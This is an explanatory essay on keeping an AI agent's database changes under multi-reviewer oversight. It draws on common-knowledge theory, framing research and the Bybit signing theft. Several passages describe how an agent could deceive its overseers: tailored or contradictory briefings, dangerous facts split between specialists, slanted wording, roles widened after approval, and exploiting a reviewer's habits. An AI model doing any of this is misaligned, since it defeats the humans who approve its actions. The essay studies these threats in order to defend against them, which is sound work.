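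L may be zero for an AI agent, which has no salary or licence to lose. The company can switch it off or retrain it, but whether that deters the agent depends on what it is trying to achieve and whether it takes future consequences into account. An agent whose goal is to get this one change through might accept being switched off afterwards. Penalties also won't deter the equivocation that happens by accident, as when a model writes five tailored briefings and contradicts itself on a detail.

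Deterrence should work better on the company that supplies the agent. The company has a reputation to protect, and all copies of a model are likely to share a fault, so one signed contradiction could make every customer doubt the product. That gives the supplier a good reason to test for equivocation before release. A check that finishes before the gate opens doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because any contradiction it finds blocks the change.

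## What reviewers must know about each other's knowledge

Logs and witnesses can show that all five reviewers received consistent briefings, but not what each reviewer understood or whether the others know what she understood. Suppose the security engineer spots a dangerous flaw in the database change. Her options may depend on whether the administrator has spotted it too, whether she knows that he has, and whether he knows that she knows. Computer scientists and economists have worked out which of these layers of knowledge matter for which kinds of joint action.

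### Five levels of group knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define knowledge so that a reviewer knows a fact if it is true in every situation that would give her exactly the view she has now. Nobody can know a falsehood in this sense, however firmly they believe it. They also define increasingly strong levels of group knowledge. In the table, φ is the fact that anyone with the reporting account's password can copy every customer record from outside the company.

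| Level | Symbol | Meaning | In the database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Dφ | Anyone who knew everything the members know would know φ | The engineer knows about the outside connections and the administrator knows about the customer table, but nobody has combined the two |
| Someone knows | Sφ | At least one member knows φ | The engineer reads the administrator's briefing and works out the danger |
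| Everyone knows | Eφ | Every member knows φ | She telephones the other four one by one, without mentioning the other calls |
| Everyone knows that everyone knows | E²φ | Every member knows Eφ | She calls each of them again to say that she has told all the others |
| Common knowledge | Cφ | Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on without end | She explains the danger aloud on a call with all five present |

Each level implies all the levels above it in the table. In a parallel computer whose processors work from one shared memory, the levels coincide, because whatever one processor can know, they all know. Reviewers who read at different times and talk in pairs can be at any level.

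Under this definition, a reviewer knows everything that follows from her view, whether or not she has noticed it. If the agent attaches the full file to every briefing, all five reviewers "know" about the flaw even if none of them has opened the attachment. The definition can therefore overstate what human reviewers actually know, and for them the levels describe the most knowledge that a set of views could support.

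### Why telling everyone separately is not enough

A well-known puzzle shows what common knowledge adds. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, then asks each whether they can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both reason perfectly and answer truthfully at the same moment.

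Both say no, because each sees mud on the other. The father asks again. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, realised he was the muddy one and said yes the first time. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes.

The father told the children only what each could already see, yet without his announcement they would answer "no" every time he asked. Alice can learn from Bob's first "no" only because she knows he has heard that somebody is muddy. Before the announcement, everyone knew there was mud (E), but not everyone knew that everyone knew it (E²), because Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. In general, k muddy children need k layers of this knowledge (Eᵏ), and they work out the answer when their father asks for the kth time.

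Halpern and Moses point out that if the father had told each child separately, without the others noticing, "this information would have been of no help at all". The same problem arises when an agent briefs reviewers separately. Even if the agent is completely honest and sends all five reviewers the same accurate warning about the outside connections, each reviewer knows about the connections but cannot tell whether the others do. If the agent read the warning aloud on a call with all five, each reviewer would also learn that the other four had heard it.

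Halpern and Moses take from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall two ordinary ways a group comes to have common knowledge. Its members can be present together when something happens, or they can belong to a community where everyone is known to have learned the same thing, as drivers have learned what a red light means. Reviewers can use both, by meeting and by learning the same written procedure when they are appointed.

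### The coordinated attack

A fixed number of layers is always enough in the muddy children puzzle, but some tasks can't be done with any fixed number. The standard example is another story about generals, in which the generals are honest and only their messenger is unreliable.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. General A sends a messenger to General B proposing an attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives safely. A doesn't know that he arrived, so A won't attack without an acknowledgement. B sends one, but B knows that A is waiting for it, so B won't attack without knowing that it arrived. A must then send the messenger back to confirm, and A has the same worry about whether the confirmation arrives.

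No plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plans did, and take the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it got through, so that general attacks in either case. The other general must then also attack in either case, because the plan never lets anyone attack alone. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. A plan that needs no messages can't work either, because B would never hear of the attack. The argument depends on the principle that someone who has the same information in two situations must do the same thing in both, which Halpern (2018) states in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*.

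Halpern and Moses explain the failure with two theorems. First, under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. Each general's own attack is proof that the other is attacking, each knows that the other has this proof, and so on. Second, if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Two generals who can see the same clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but an unreliable messenger cannot give them common knowledge of a plan. So generals who insist on a guarantee never attack. This holds even if they require only that when one attacks, the other eventually attacks too.

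Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when every message is sure to arrive. Suppose each message takes either no time or exactly one minute, and the engineer sends the administrator a warning without the sending time. She can't be sure he has it until a minute has passed. He doesn't know how long it took, so he can't be sure that she is sure until a minute after he receives it, and she can't be sure of that until two minutes after she sent it. Each further layer of "she knows that he knows" takes another minute, so they never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and she includes the sending time, they reach it after one minute.

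### Two reviewers who both know and both approve

The generals want a guarantee, but people usually accept a small risk if the reward is worth it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even players who weigh risks and rewards can fail to attack after ten successful acknowledgements.

The game fits a sign-off with a four-of-five rule, where it takes two refusals to block a change. Suppose three reviewers will approve whatever happens, so that the engineer and the administrator can stop the change only by refusing together. Whoever refuses alone achieves nothing and gets the blame for obstruction. With numbers in place of Rubinstein's letters, the payoffs are:

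| | Change is sound | Change is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 1 each | 0 each |
| Only one refuses | −2 for the one who refuses, 0 for the other | −2 for the one who refuses, 0 for the other |
| Both refuse | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose 20% of changes are dangerous and only the engineer can tell which. When a change is dangerous, her computer automatically notifies the administrator's computer, which automatically sends back a confirmation. Her computer then confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 10% chance of being lost. Each reviewer sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and then both vote.

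The engineer approves sound changes. If the administrator has received nothing, the change is about 98% likely to be sound, so he approves as well. If the engineer's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message was lost (a 10% chance) or it arrived and the reply was lost (9%). The chance that he never heard from her, and will therefore approve, is 10/19, or 53%. If she refuses, she can expect at best 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.6, while approving gives her 0, so she approves even though she knows the change is dangerous.

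The administrator knows that she would approve. If he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, there is again a 53% chance that his message was lost, in which case she would approve, so he approves too. The same reasoning applies at every step, so both approve even after twenty messages, when both know about the danger and know that the other knows. Rubinstein's result requires that the loss from acting alone be greater than the gain from acting together, and that the dangerous case be less likely than the sound one. It holds however small the chance that a message is lost.

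Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, changed the game so that messages are voluntary and sending one slightly reduces the sender's payoff. In one equilibrium, one player sends a single message, and the players coordinate whenever it arrives. In the example, the engineer would send one warning, expect no reply, and refuse. She would be right 90% of the time, and her expected payoff would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, minus the small deduction for sending. The automatic confirmations did harm because each reviewer had to worry about a missing reply. But in another equilibrium, the players ignore all messages.

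Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. Five reviewers who talk in overlapping pairs and trios may therefore be as unable to coordinate as two who write to each other. Coles and Shorrer find in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that players may be able to act together if their messages tend to arrive or fail together. This is a reason to send a warning through one channel that reaches either everybody or nobody, instead of through five separate ones.

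### Substitutes that reviewers can attain

Even people in the same room cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense. Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact can become common knowledge if there is any uncertainty about when each participant learns it. The muddy children don't all grasp their father's sentence at the same instant, so even his announcement does not create strict common knowledge. Halpern and Moses therefore define weaker versions that real systems can achieve.

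| Version | What happens | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a time bound | Everyone learns the fact, and that it has this status, within the same short interval | A broadcast that reaches everyone at nearly the same time | A warning appears on all five screens within a minute |
| Eventual | Everyone learns both sooner or later | Reliable delivery, with no deadline | The warning reaches a reviewer when she returns from leave |
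| Timestamped | Everyone knows both at a stated time on their own clock | Delivery within a known time and a rough limit on how far clocks differ | A notice takes effect at 14:00, by which time everyone has it |

Timestamped common knowledge seems best suited to sign-off, because a review already has stages. If voting opens at 14:00, reviewers can learn about a flaw at different times, as long as they all learn before then. When all clocks agree exactly, timestamped common knowledge is equivalent to ordinary common knowledge. When clocks differ by up to a minute, reviewers reach common knowledge within a minute of each other. The eventual version, like reliable broadcast, may come too late for the vote.

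Reviewers can't reach even eventual common knowledge through messages that may never arrive, so on an unreliable network they have to accept some chance of failing to coordinate. Halpern and Moses note that the generals can easily find a plan if they accept a small chance of failure. If General A sends three messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of getting lost, and then attacks regardless, A has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking alone.

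Common p-belief is the most useful version of this idea. It holds when everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on making music in groups, explains that when p is close to 1, people have nearly the same reasons to act as under common knowledge. The electronic mail game lacks this high shared confidence because, however many messages have arrived, whoever sent the last one is only 47% sure that it got through. On a call with all five reviewers, by contrast, each might be 99% sure that the others heard.

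### Does oversight need common knowledge?

One might argue that reviewers whom an agent briefs separately can't really oversee it, because oversight is a form of coordinated action, coordinated action needs common knowledge, and these reviewers don't have it.

The third premise is true, but it also applies to reviewers who sit around one table. They don't have common knowledge in the strict sense either, so if oversight required it, oversight would never have been possible. The second premise is true only of action that must be simultaneous and certain. The first premise is the weakest, because most of what reviewers do isn't coordinated action of this kind.

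| Task | What reviewers must know |
|---|---|
| Having the gate count votes | Nothing about one another |
| Stopping a change with a veto | One person with a veto knows the flaw |
| Blocking under three-of-five, when refusing costs nothing | Three reviewers each know the flaw |
| Relying on a colleague's check | What the colleague saw |
| Refusing together, when refusing alone is costly | Close to common knowledge |

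The gate handles the coordination that the generals had to manage by messenger, so reviewers don't have to act at the same time or even know who the others are. This allows people in different cities to sign off on a change, but it also gives an agent something to exploit, because three reviewers can authorise a change together without ever finding out that their reasons for approving it were incompatible.

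A reviewer with a veto needs even less. If the engineer knows about the flaw and can block the change alone, it doesn't matter whether anybody else knows, or knows that she does. The difficulty in the case of the outside connections and the customer table was that the reviewers had only distributed knowledge of the danger, meaning that their combined information revealed it but no individual knew it. Halpern and Moses use "fact discovery" for the step from distributed knowledge to at least one person knowing, and "fact publication" for the step to common knowledge. An organisation that gives its reviewers vetoes should spend its effort on fact discovery.

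*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) offers a way to count how many people can stop an action. A person counts if, at some point on the way to the harm, she could have prevented it alone, whatever the others did next. An arrangement has *peer k-oversight* if at least k people meet this test for every possible harm. In the paper's example, three people vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and the majority decides. All three vote to kill it, so none of them could have saved the cat alone.

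A three-of-five gate also scores zero on this measure. If all five reviewers are willing to approve, any one of them can refuse and the change still passes, even if they vote one after another. Requiring unanimity scores five, and requiring the security engineer to be among the three scores one. Mohsen and Naumov also prove that if an arrangement achieves k-oversight, the same decisions can be redistributed among only k people and still achieve it. A company that wants two people to be able to stop any change therefore needs two vetoes, and a larger panel adds nothing on this measure.

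However, the measure does not account for deception. It assumes that each participant can base her choice on the facts, so it counts a reviewer who had a veto but believed a false briefing as someone who could have stopped the harm. Five reviewers with vetoes protect the database only if at least one of them knows about the flaw.

To rely on a colleague's approval, a reviewer must also know what the colleague was shown. In the case of the two true briefings, the administrator could infer from the engineer's approval that she had no objection to what she saw, but he didn't know what that was. Had he known that her briefing covered the outside connections and left out the customer table, he would have known that she hadn't checked the combination. She doesn't need to know that he knows what she saw. It would still help if she knew that he was relying on her, since she might otherwise only glance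 at a point, believing that he was checking it as well.

### When refusing alone is costly

Joint refusal is the case that most resembles the coordinated attack. Suppose the product launch is on Monday, the chief executive wants the change, and anyone who objects alone will get into trouble and achieve nothing. A reviewer who knows about the flaw may then approve anyway, like the engineer in the electronic mail game.

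But the company can change how much a reviewer loses by refusing alone. Suppose it protects lone objectors well enough that the loss in the game falls from 2 to 0.5. The engineer who has sent one message and heard nothing now expects 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.2, from refusing, provided the administrator will refuse whenever her message arrives. Approving would give her 0, so she refuses. The administrator knows this and refuses when he hears from her. Rubinstein's chain of reasoning therefore fails at its second step, and one delivered message is enough for both to refuse. If she lost nothing by refusing alone, she could refuse without sending a message. Reducing that loss is probably easier than establishing common knowledge among five busy people.

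Experiments suggest that people do respond to these levels. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, asked participants to imagine being a baker who could take a chance on making hot dog buns. This paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only if the price was high enough. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* puts the total at 1,033 people over four experiments. What varied was how the baker learned the price:

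- **Private knowledge:** A messenger told the baker the price but didn't tell the butcher.
- **Shared knowledge:** The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- **Shared knowledge with one more layer:** The butcher also knew that the baker knew, but didn't know that the baker knew this.
- **Common knowledge:** A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Thomas and colleagues found that more people tried to coordinate when a loudspeaker announced the opportunity than when they had only private or shared knowledge of it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10% of those with private knowledge tried, as did just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge. A warning that each reviewer receives alone may therefore lead to few refusals, and the same warning on a group call to many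 more. However, the experiment involved selling hot dogs and buns, while refusing to sign off could offend a chief executive, so we can't infer much about sign-off from the percentages themselves.

The messenger in that experiment made it clear who knew what. Real reviewers have to work this out, and people seem to do this badly. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 participants played a two-person game in three experiments. Coordinating safely on the best outcome required common knowledge of a certain fact, but the rules made this impossible by limiting the depth to which players could share it. Most players acted as if they had common knowledge even when the depth was quite shallow. They also said they were certain the other player would do the same, and they incurred substantial penalties when they were wrong.

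De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found that most participants judged correctly but some made the same error. Participants watched videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in plain view of each other or while each was hidden. They were then asked whether it was justified to attribute to the guards a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that he knows". When the guards could see each other, 89.5% of participants correctly agreed. When the guards were hidden, 17.5% still agreed, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything.

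These results make Rubinstein's outcome, in which two well-informed reviewers both approve, seem less likely in practice than in the game. People don't usually reason through twenty layers of doubt. The more likely failure is that the engineer receives a private warning, assumes everyone else knows too, and refuses alone while her colleagues approve. A call with all five present would prevent this, and people reliably understand that everyone on such a call knows what the others heard.

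### Knowing how colleagues decide

Even common knowledge of all the facts may not be enough for reviewers to agree on a result. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, study two parties who start with different values and must settle on one. The parties exchange their values reliably, so the values are common knowledge. One party then chooses without announcing the choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the result is common knowledge if and only if that party's way of choosing is common knowledge.

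Suppose the engineer wants the new permission to last one day and the administrator wants 30 days. Each knows what the other wants, and they leave it to the engineer to enter the figure. He always takes the shorter period, so he enters one day. If the administrator doesn't know his rule, she doesn't know the figure. If she knows the rule but he doesn't know that she does, he can't count on her knowing the figure and may be surprised when she plans around it. He could avoid both problems by telling her the figure on a call.

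A rule matters more when reviewers draw conclusions from a colleague's actions. Sierra Miranda and Studer illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Cards must be played in order, starting with a 1. Suppose the first player uses her only hint to tell the third player that she holds a 2. The second player can conclude that she herself holds the 1, but only if she knows how the first player chooses hints. The first player can safely give this hint only if she knows that the second player knows this.

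Silence can work the same way during a review. Suppose the privacy lawyer comments on every change that touches personal data, and this time she approves without comment. The administrator's briefing describes a customer table full of personal data. If he knows her habit, he can tell that something is wrong, probably that her briefing left out the table, but if he doesn't, her silence looks like reassurance. A company can make such habits common knowledge by writing down what each reviewer always comments on and going through the list with all of them together. The agent may be able to read the list too, and could then mention one harmless item of personal data in the lawyer's briefing to prompt her usual comment.

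## Whether reviewers see the same thing, and whether it is what gets executed

Reviewers can compare briefings, check fingerprints or hold a call to make sure they have the same view of a change, but it isn't obvious what "the same" should mean. The privacy lawyer and the database administrator need different summaries, and a language model that writes the same summary twice will usually word it differently. Even if all five briefings are identical, they can misdescribe the file that the gate executes.

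### Three definitions of the same view

A company could adopt any of these definitions:

- **Identical text:** All reviewers read the same words.
- **One record:** Reviewers may read different words, but each text comes from one fixed record by a procedure that others can rerun.
- **Same decision:** Reviewers may read different words, as long as no reviewer would decide differently after reading another version.

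Identical text is the easiest kind of match to check because reviewers only have to compare fingerprints, and a gate that counts only matching approvals relies on the text being identical. But reviewers may see different things even when the stored text is the same. A spreadsheet can hide a column on one reviewer's screen, and a document that inserts today's date will look different tomorrow. *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (Soderstrom, 2014) therefore proposes signing exactly the visual impression. This establishes what everyone saw, though the statement they saw may be false.

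To use the one-record definition, the company fixes the record, here the file that the gate will execute, and writes a rule for each role. The lawyer's rule lists every column of personal data that the change opens up, and the administrator's lists every command. Anyone with the file and the lawyer's rule can regenerate her summary and compare it with the one she received. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* uses a similar method for documents in XML, a format that can store content separately from its appearance. The style sheets that turn the content into a readable page have their own signatures, so a reader can detect a substitute style sheet that hides a paragraph.

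Under this definition, the agent can't tell the engineer that the permission expires and the administrator that it is permanent, because the file has only one expiry setting. But rerunning a rule shows only that the summary follows the rule. A rule that leaves out deletion permissions will leave them out every time, so someone other than the agent should write the rules. If a language model writes the summary, a second run may produce different wording even if nobody has cheated. One solution is to have ordinary software extract the tables, permissions and dates, and let the model add an explanation that reviewers know is less reliable.

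The same-decision definition comes closest to what the company cares about, but the result depends on which texts the company compares. One of the two true briefings was about outside connections and the other was about the customer table. The engineer would have approved after reading either one, because neither fact alone would have made her refuse. The briefings therefore count as the same view if the company compares them only with each other. Comparing each with the complete file is the better standard, and by that standard neither briefing gives the same view as the file, because she would have refused the whole change if she had properly understood the file.

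This definition is also hard to test, because once the engineer has read one version, she can't judge the other afresh. The company would have to randomly assign reviewers to different versions and compare approval rates. Five reviewers are too few for that, but the company could test its standard summaries on a larger group in advance.

| Case | Identical text | One record (the file) | Same decision as on the full file |
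|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summaries for the lawyer and the administrator | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| "Expires" to one reviewer, "permanent" to another | Caught | Caught | Caught if it would change a vote |
| "Read only" to all five, when the file also permits deletion | Missed | Caught if the rules cover deletion | Caught if it would change a vote |
| Outside connections to one specialist, customer table to another | Same alarm as for honest summaries | Missed | Caught |
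| The same facts worded to sound better or worse | Caught only if the wordings differ between reviewers | Missed if the rules allow either wording | Caught if the wording changes votes |

The one-record definition seems best for everyday use, because software can apply it to every change. It misses dangerous combinations and slanted wording, which the company would have to check for separately.

### The same facts in different words

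Two logically equivalent descriptions can lead people to different decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They told 152 students that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. They told another 155 that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

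| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 out of 600 people means 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the different answers by saying that people tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks to avoid losses. Saving 200 lives feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people take the certain gain. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so they gamble to avoid a certain loss. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

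An agent could use this effect without writing anything false. Suppose a fault has stopped 600 reports from working. A narrow change to the access rules would certainly restore 200 of them, while a broad one has a one-third chance of restoring all 600 and a two-thirds chance of restoring none. An agent that prefers the broad change would describe the narrow one as losing 400 reports. If five reviewers reacted like the students and decided independently, at least three would choose the broad change 14% of the time with the "saved" wording and 93% of the time with the "lost" wording. A majority vote amplifies the effect because the wording pushes all five reviewers the same way.

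Later studies usually find a smaller effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 project (Many Labs), repeated 13 psychological experiments in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. The disease problem replicated, but *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) puts the effect in that project at 53–67% of its original size. If the gap between the wordings were 30 percentage points instead of 50, the chance of a majority for the broad change would still rise from about 28% to 81%.

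One objection is that the two descriptions may not be equivalent, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Joe and Leif (2013) tested a similar criticism by the psychologist David Mandel in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect survived more precise wording.

Gaines's own replication failed. In autumn 2020, 1,000 Americans considered a version about lifting Covid restrictions, and the wording changed the share choosing the certain outcome by only about 5 points, which may be chance. The gap was about 20 points among those who knew somebody who had died of Covid. That counts against one possible explanation for the small overall effect, that people are harder to sway when a choice feels real, but this group was too small to show much. Most of 11 other estimates from 2020 were at least as large as the Many Labs result, and none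 was as large as the original.

Gaines also gave a third group both figures, deaths and lives saved, and this group chose the certain outcome more often than either of the other two. Giving reviewers both figures may still be fairer, but we can't assume it cancels the effect of wording. A company can at least decide the wording before it knows what the agent will propose, so the agent can't pick whichever version suits each change.

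The way an agent divides a proposal can matter as much as its wording. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two choices about gambles on the same page. Of these, 73% chose a pair that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combinations directly to another 86 people, all 86 chose the better one. Reviewers who consider the outside connections and the customer table as separate requests may also make two reasonable decisions that are bad together, even if each reviewer sees both requests. Software that combines the requests into one description would help.

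### What the Bybit signers saw and what they signed

The gate may execute something other than what reviewers read. This happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. A program on the network controlled the wallet and released funds only with enough signatures. Bybit required three (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). Each signer reviewed a transaction on a website and approved it on a hardware wallet, a device that holds the signer's key and has its own screen.

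That day the signers meant to make a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. According to the security firm CertiK, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction details on the genuine website. Rivas and colleagues also infer from the technical evidence that the site displayed the intended transfer. But the signers' devices received a different instruction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one belonging to the thieves. Three people signed it, which made it valid, and the thieves took about $1.46 billion.

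Bybit's signers all appear to have seen the same false display. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports interim findings by the security firm Sygnia, which found the same tampering on every computer used to start or sign the transaction. Comparing screens or adding a fourth or fifth signer would therefore not have helped, because every screen would have shown the same false information. Comparing the hardware devices probably wouldn't have helped either, since they had all received the same malicious instruction. The discrepancy was between each signer's computer and hardware device.

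Zhou admitted not checking the transaction on the device before signing. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes an analyst at the blockchain firm Chainalysis who also says the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. But even careful signers might have missed the difference. The destination address had changed, and a field called "operation" had gone from 0 to 1, a setting that lets outside code run with the wallet's powers. The instruction was labelled "transfer", like an ordinary payment. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same operation setting in January, so even someone who noticed the 1 might have thought it normal.

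### The check that would have shown the difference

Trail of Bits, in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, recommends checking each transaction on a separate, secure computer. Combined with the firm's later advice on reading the contents, the check works like this:

1. A program on the separate computer obtains the pending transaction, translates it into readable fields and computes its fingerprint.
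2. The signer confirms that the fields match what they intend to do.
3. The signer compares the fingerprint with the one on the hardware device, character by character.

Both comparisons are necessary. If the separate computer had received the intended transfer, its fingerprint would have differed from the one on the device. If it had received the malicious instruction, the fingerprints would have matched, but the signer could have noticed the unfamiliar address and the changed operation. The separate computer must not take its display from the same website, or it might show the same false information.

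Trail of Bits based part of its analysis on information available outside Bybit, so it may be wrong about which checks the company already had. In *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), Trail of Bits estimates that a thorough check takes several minutes and doubts that many users ever do one. A few minutes is little time to spend protecting more than a billion dollars, but it is a much greater burden for a reviewer whose agent proposes forty changes a day.

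An earlier theft shows why the check should run on a separate computer. In October 2024, thieves used a similar method to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender. Its developers' computers were compromised. The developers performed more than one check, including simulating the transactions to see what each would do before sending it, and the simulation results looked normal. According to CertiK, neither the simulations nor a manual review of the screen could reveal the deception.

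A company can also reduce how much reviewers need to notice. Rivas and colleagues suggest a service that compares each transaction with fixed policies, and a simpler wallet program that can only make ordinary transfers. If Bybit's wallet could only have sent money to other Bybit wallets, the malicious instruction would have failed no matter how many people signed it.

### What you see is what you sign

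Cryptographers had described the underlying problem by 1998, when Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named the principle "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). A digital signature counts as meaningful consent only if the signer saw what the signed data meant.

Nobody can literally satisfy the principle "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call it "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. A more practical version requires a trustworthy program to produce the display from the exact data awaiting signature, on a device that the intermediary can't alter, and in terms the signer understands. Bybit's hardware devices may have met the first two conditions, but they didn't display the data in terms the signers understood.

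The EIP-712 standard was an earlier attempt to make signing more readable. It labels the fields in the data, so a device can show "operation: 1" instead of an unbroken string of characters. Some devices supported it in 2025. But one of the fields may contain another full instruction, which the standard doesn't translate, so the signer sees an unreadable block among the labeled fields.

A newer standard, ERC-7730, adds a descriptor file for each kind of transaction. The file specifies which fields the wallet displays, what they are called and how the numbers are converted. In an example from Trail of Bits, a signer without a descriptor sees an amount of 500000000000000000 and a deadline of 1715157000. With one, the device displays an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 units of a dollar-based currency, and shows the deadline as a date and time. The device does the conversion itself, so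 tampering with the signer's laptop can't change the result.

Signers now have to trust the descriptor too. If it labels a change of ownership as a "security update", the device will display that label. Bruikman (2026) explains in *Clear Signing* that anyone may submit a descriptor, independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet sets which reviewers it accepts.

### What had changed by 2026

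The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, launched Clear Signing with wallet developers and security firms on 12 May 2026. Clear Signing combines ERC-7730 with a public registry of descriptors. The hardware maker Ledger had started the project and handed control to the foundation, partly because competitors were unlikely to rely on a rival's registry. Trezor, another hardware maker, planned to finish adding Clear Signing by mid-2026.

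At the launch, descriptors still covered only a small fraction of the programs in active use on Ethereum. The research firm Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 services on 7 May. Without a descriptor, the signer sees raw data.

Wallet developers also worked on the website side of the problem. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the service Bybit used now rejects a proposed transaction if its fingerprint and signature don't match its contents. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (2026) describes WEBCAT, a tool that compares a website's code with a list signed by its developers and blocks the page if they differ. In August 2026 WEBCAT was an early test version for Firefox, and the grant was to pay for a version that wallets could build in.

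It is doubtful whether readable signing would have saved Bybit. Four Pillars argues that it could have, if the signers had checked their devices and a descriptor had stated that the transaction would replace the wallet's program. But the thieves had written the code that the transaction pointed to, and they were unlikely to supply an honest descriptor for it. The device would more likely have displayed a warning about an unknown destination, which might have been enough if signers rarely saw such warnings.

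Other things remain hard to read even with a perfect descriptor. Two programs may use the same command name for different actions. For example, one program's token transfer may deliver the full amount while another's deducts a fee. The outcome may also depend on circumstances that change after the signer looks. Four Pillars describes thieves who make a simulation show the user receiving money, then change the conditions just before the user signs. And because each wallet chooses which descriptors to trust, two people approving the same transaction on different wallets may read different descriptions of it.

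One response is to limit a transaction's outcome instead of trying to describe it. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation presented this as a next step alongside Clear Signing. The draft standard *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a wallet attach conditions to a transaction. The network would carry out the transaction, compare the accounts before and after, and undo the changes if they broke a condition, though the sender would still pay the fee. A condition that the wallet's controlling program stay unchanged would have stopped the Bybit theft. But thieves who can rewrite the transaction can also leave out the condition, so the wallet has to require it independently of whoever prepares the request.

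### Displaying a database change

A database command is easier to display than most cryptocurrency transactions. The agent's file might contain this line:

`GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON customers TO reporting;`

The line lets the reporting account read and delete rows in the customer table. With trusted rendering, every reviewer sees this exact line, and a gate that executes only the file with the approved fingerprint prevents a swap like the one at Bybit. Both protections hold as long as the agent can't alter the rendering software or the gate.

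The consequences are harder to display. Suppose the line is `GRANT analyst TO reporting;` instead. This gives the reporting account every permission of the "analyst" role without listing any of them. The agent could obtain approval while the role can only read monthly totals, then widen the role through a separate request that looks routine. The reviewers would have seen exactly what the gate executed without knowing what it would permit a week later.

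Software can work out some of these effects. It can compare the account's permissions before and after the change and show, for example, that the account will be able to read 14 more tables. Many databases can also make a change provisionally, test the resulting permissions against a limit and undo the change if they exceed it. This resembles what Forshtat and colleagues propose for Ethereum. To catch the wider role, the software would have to repeat the test whenever anyone changes the role.

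No program can calculate whether the contractor will keep the password safe or whether anyone will misuse the data. Reviewers need a prediction, and if the agent writes it, they are again relying on the agent's word. Similarly, reviewers can read every word of an email before an agent sends it without knowing how the recipient will react. They may also be able to read a command to download and run a program but learn nothing about the program itself. For such commands, the gate should at least require the program's fingerprint, since otherwise someone can replace the program after the reviewers approve the command.

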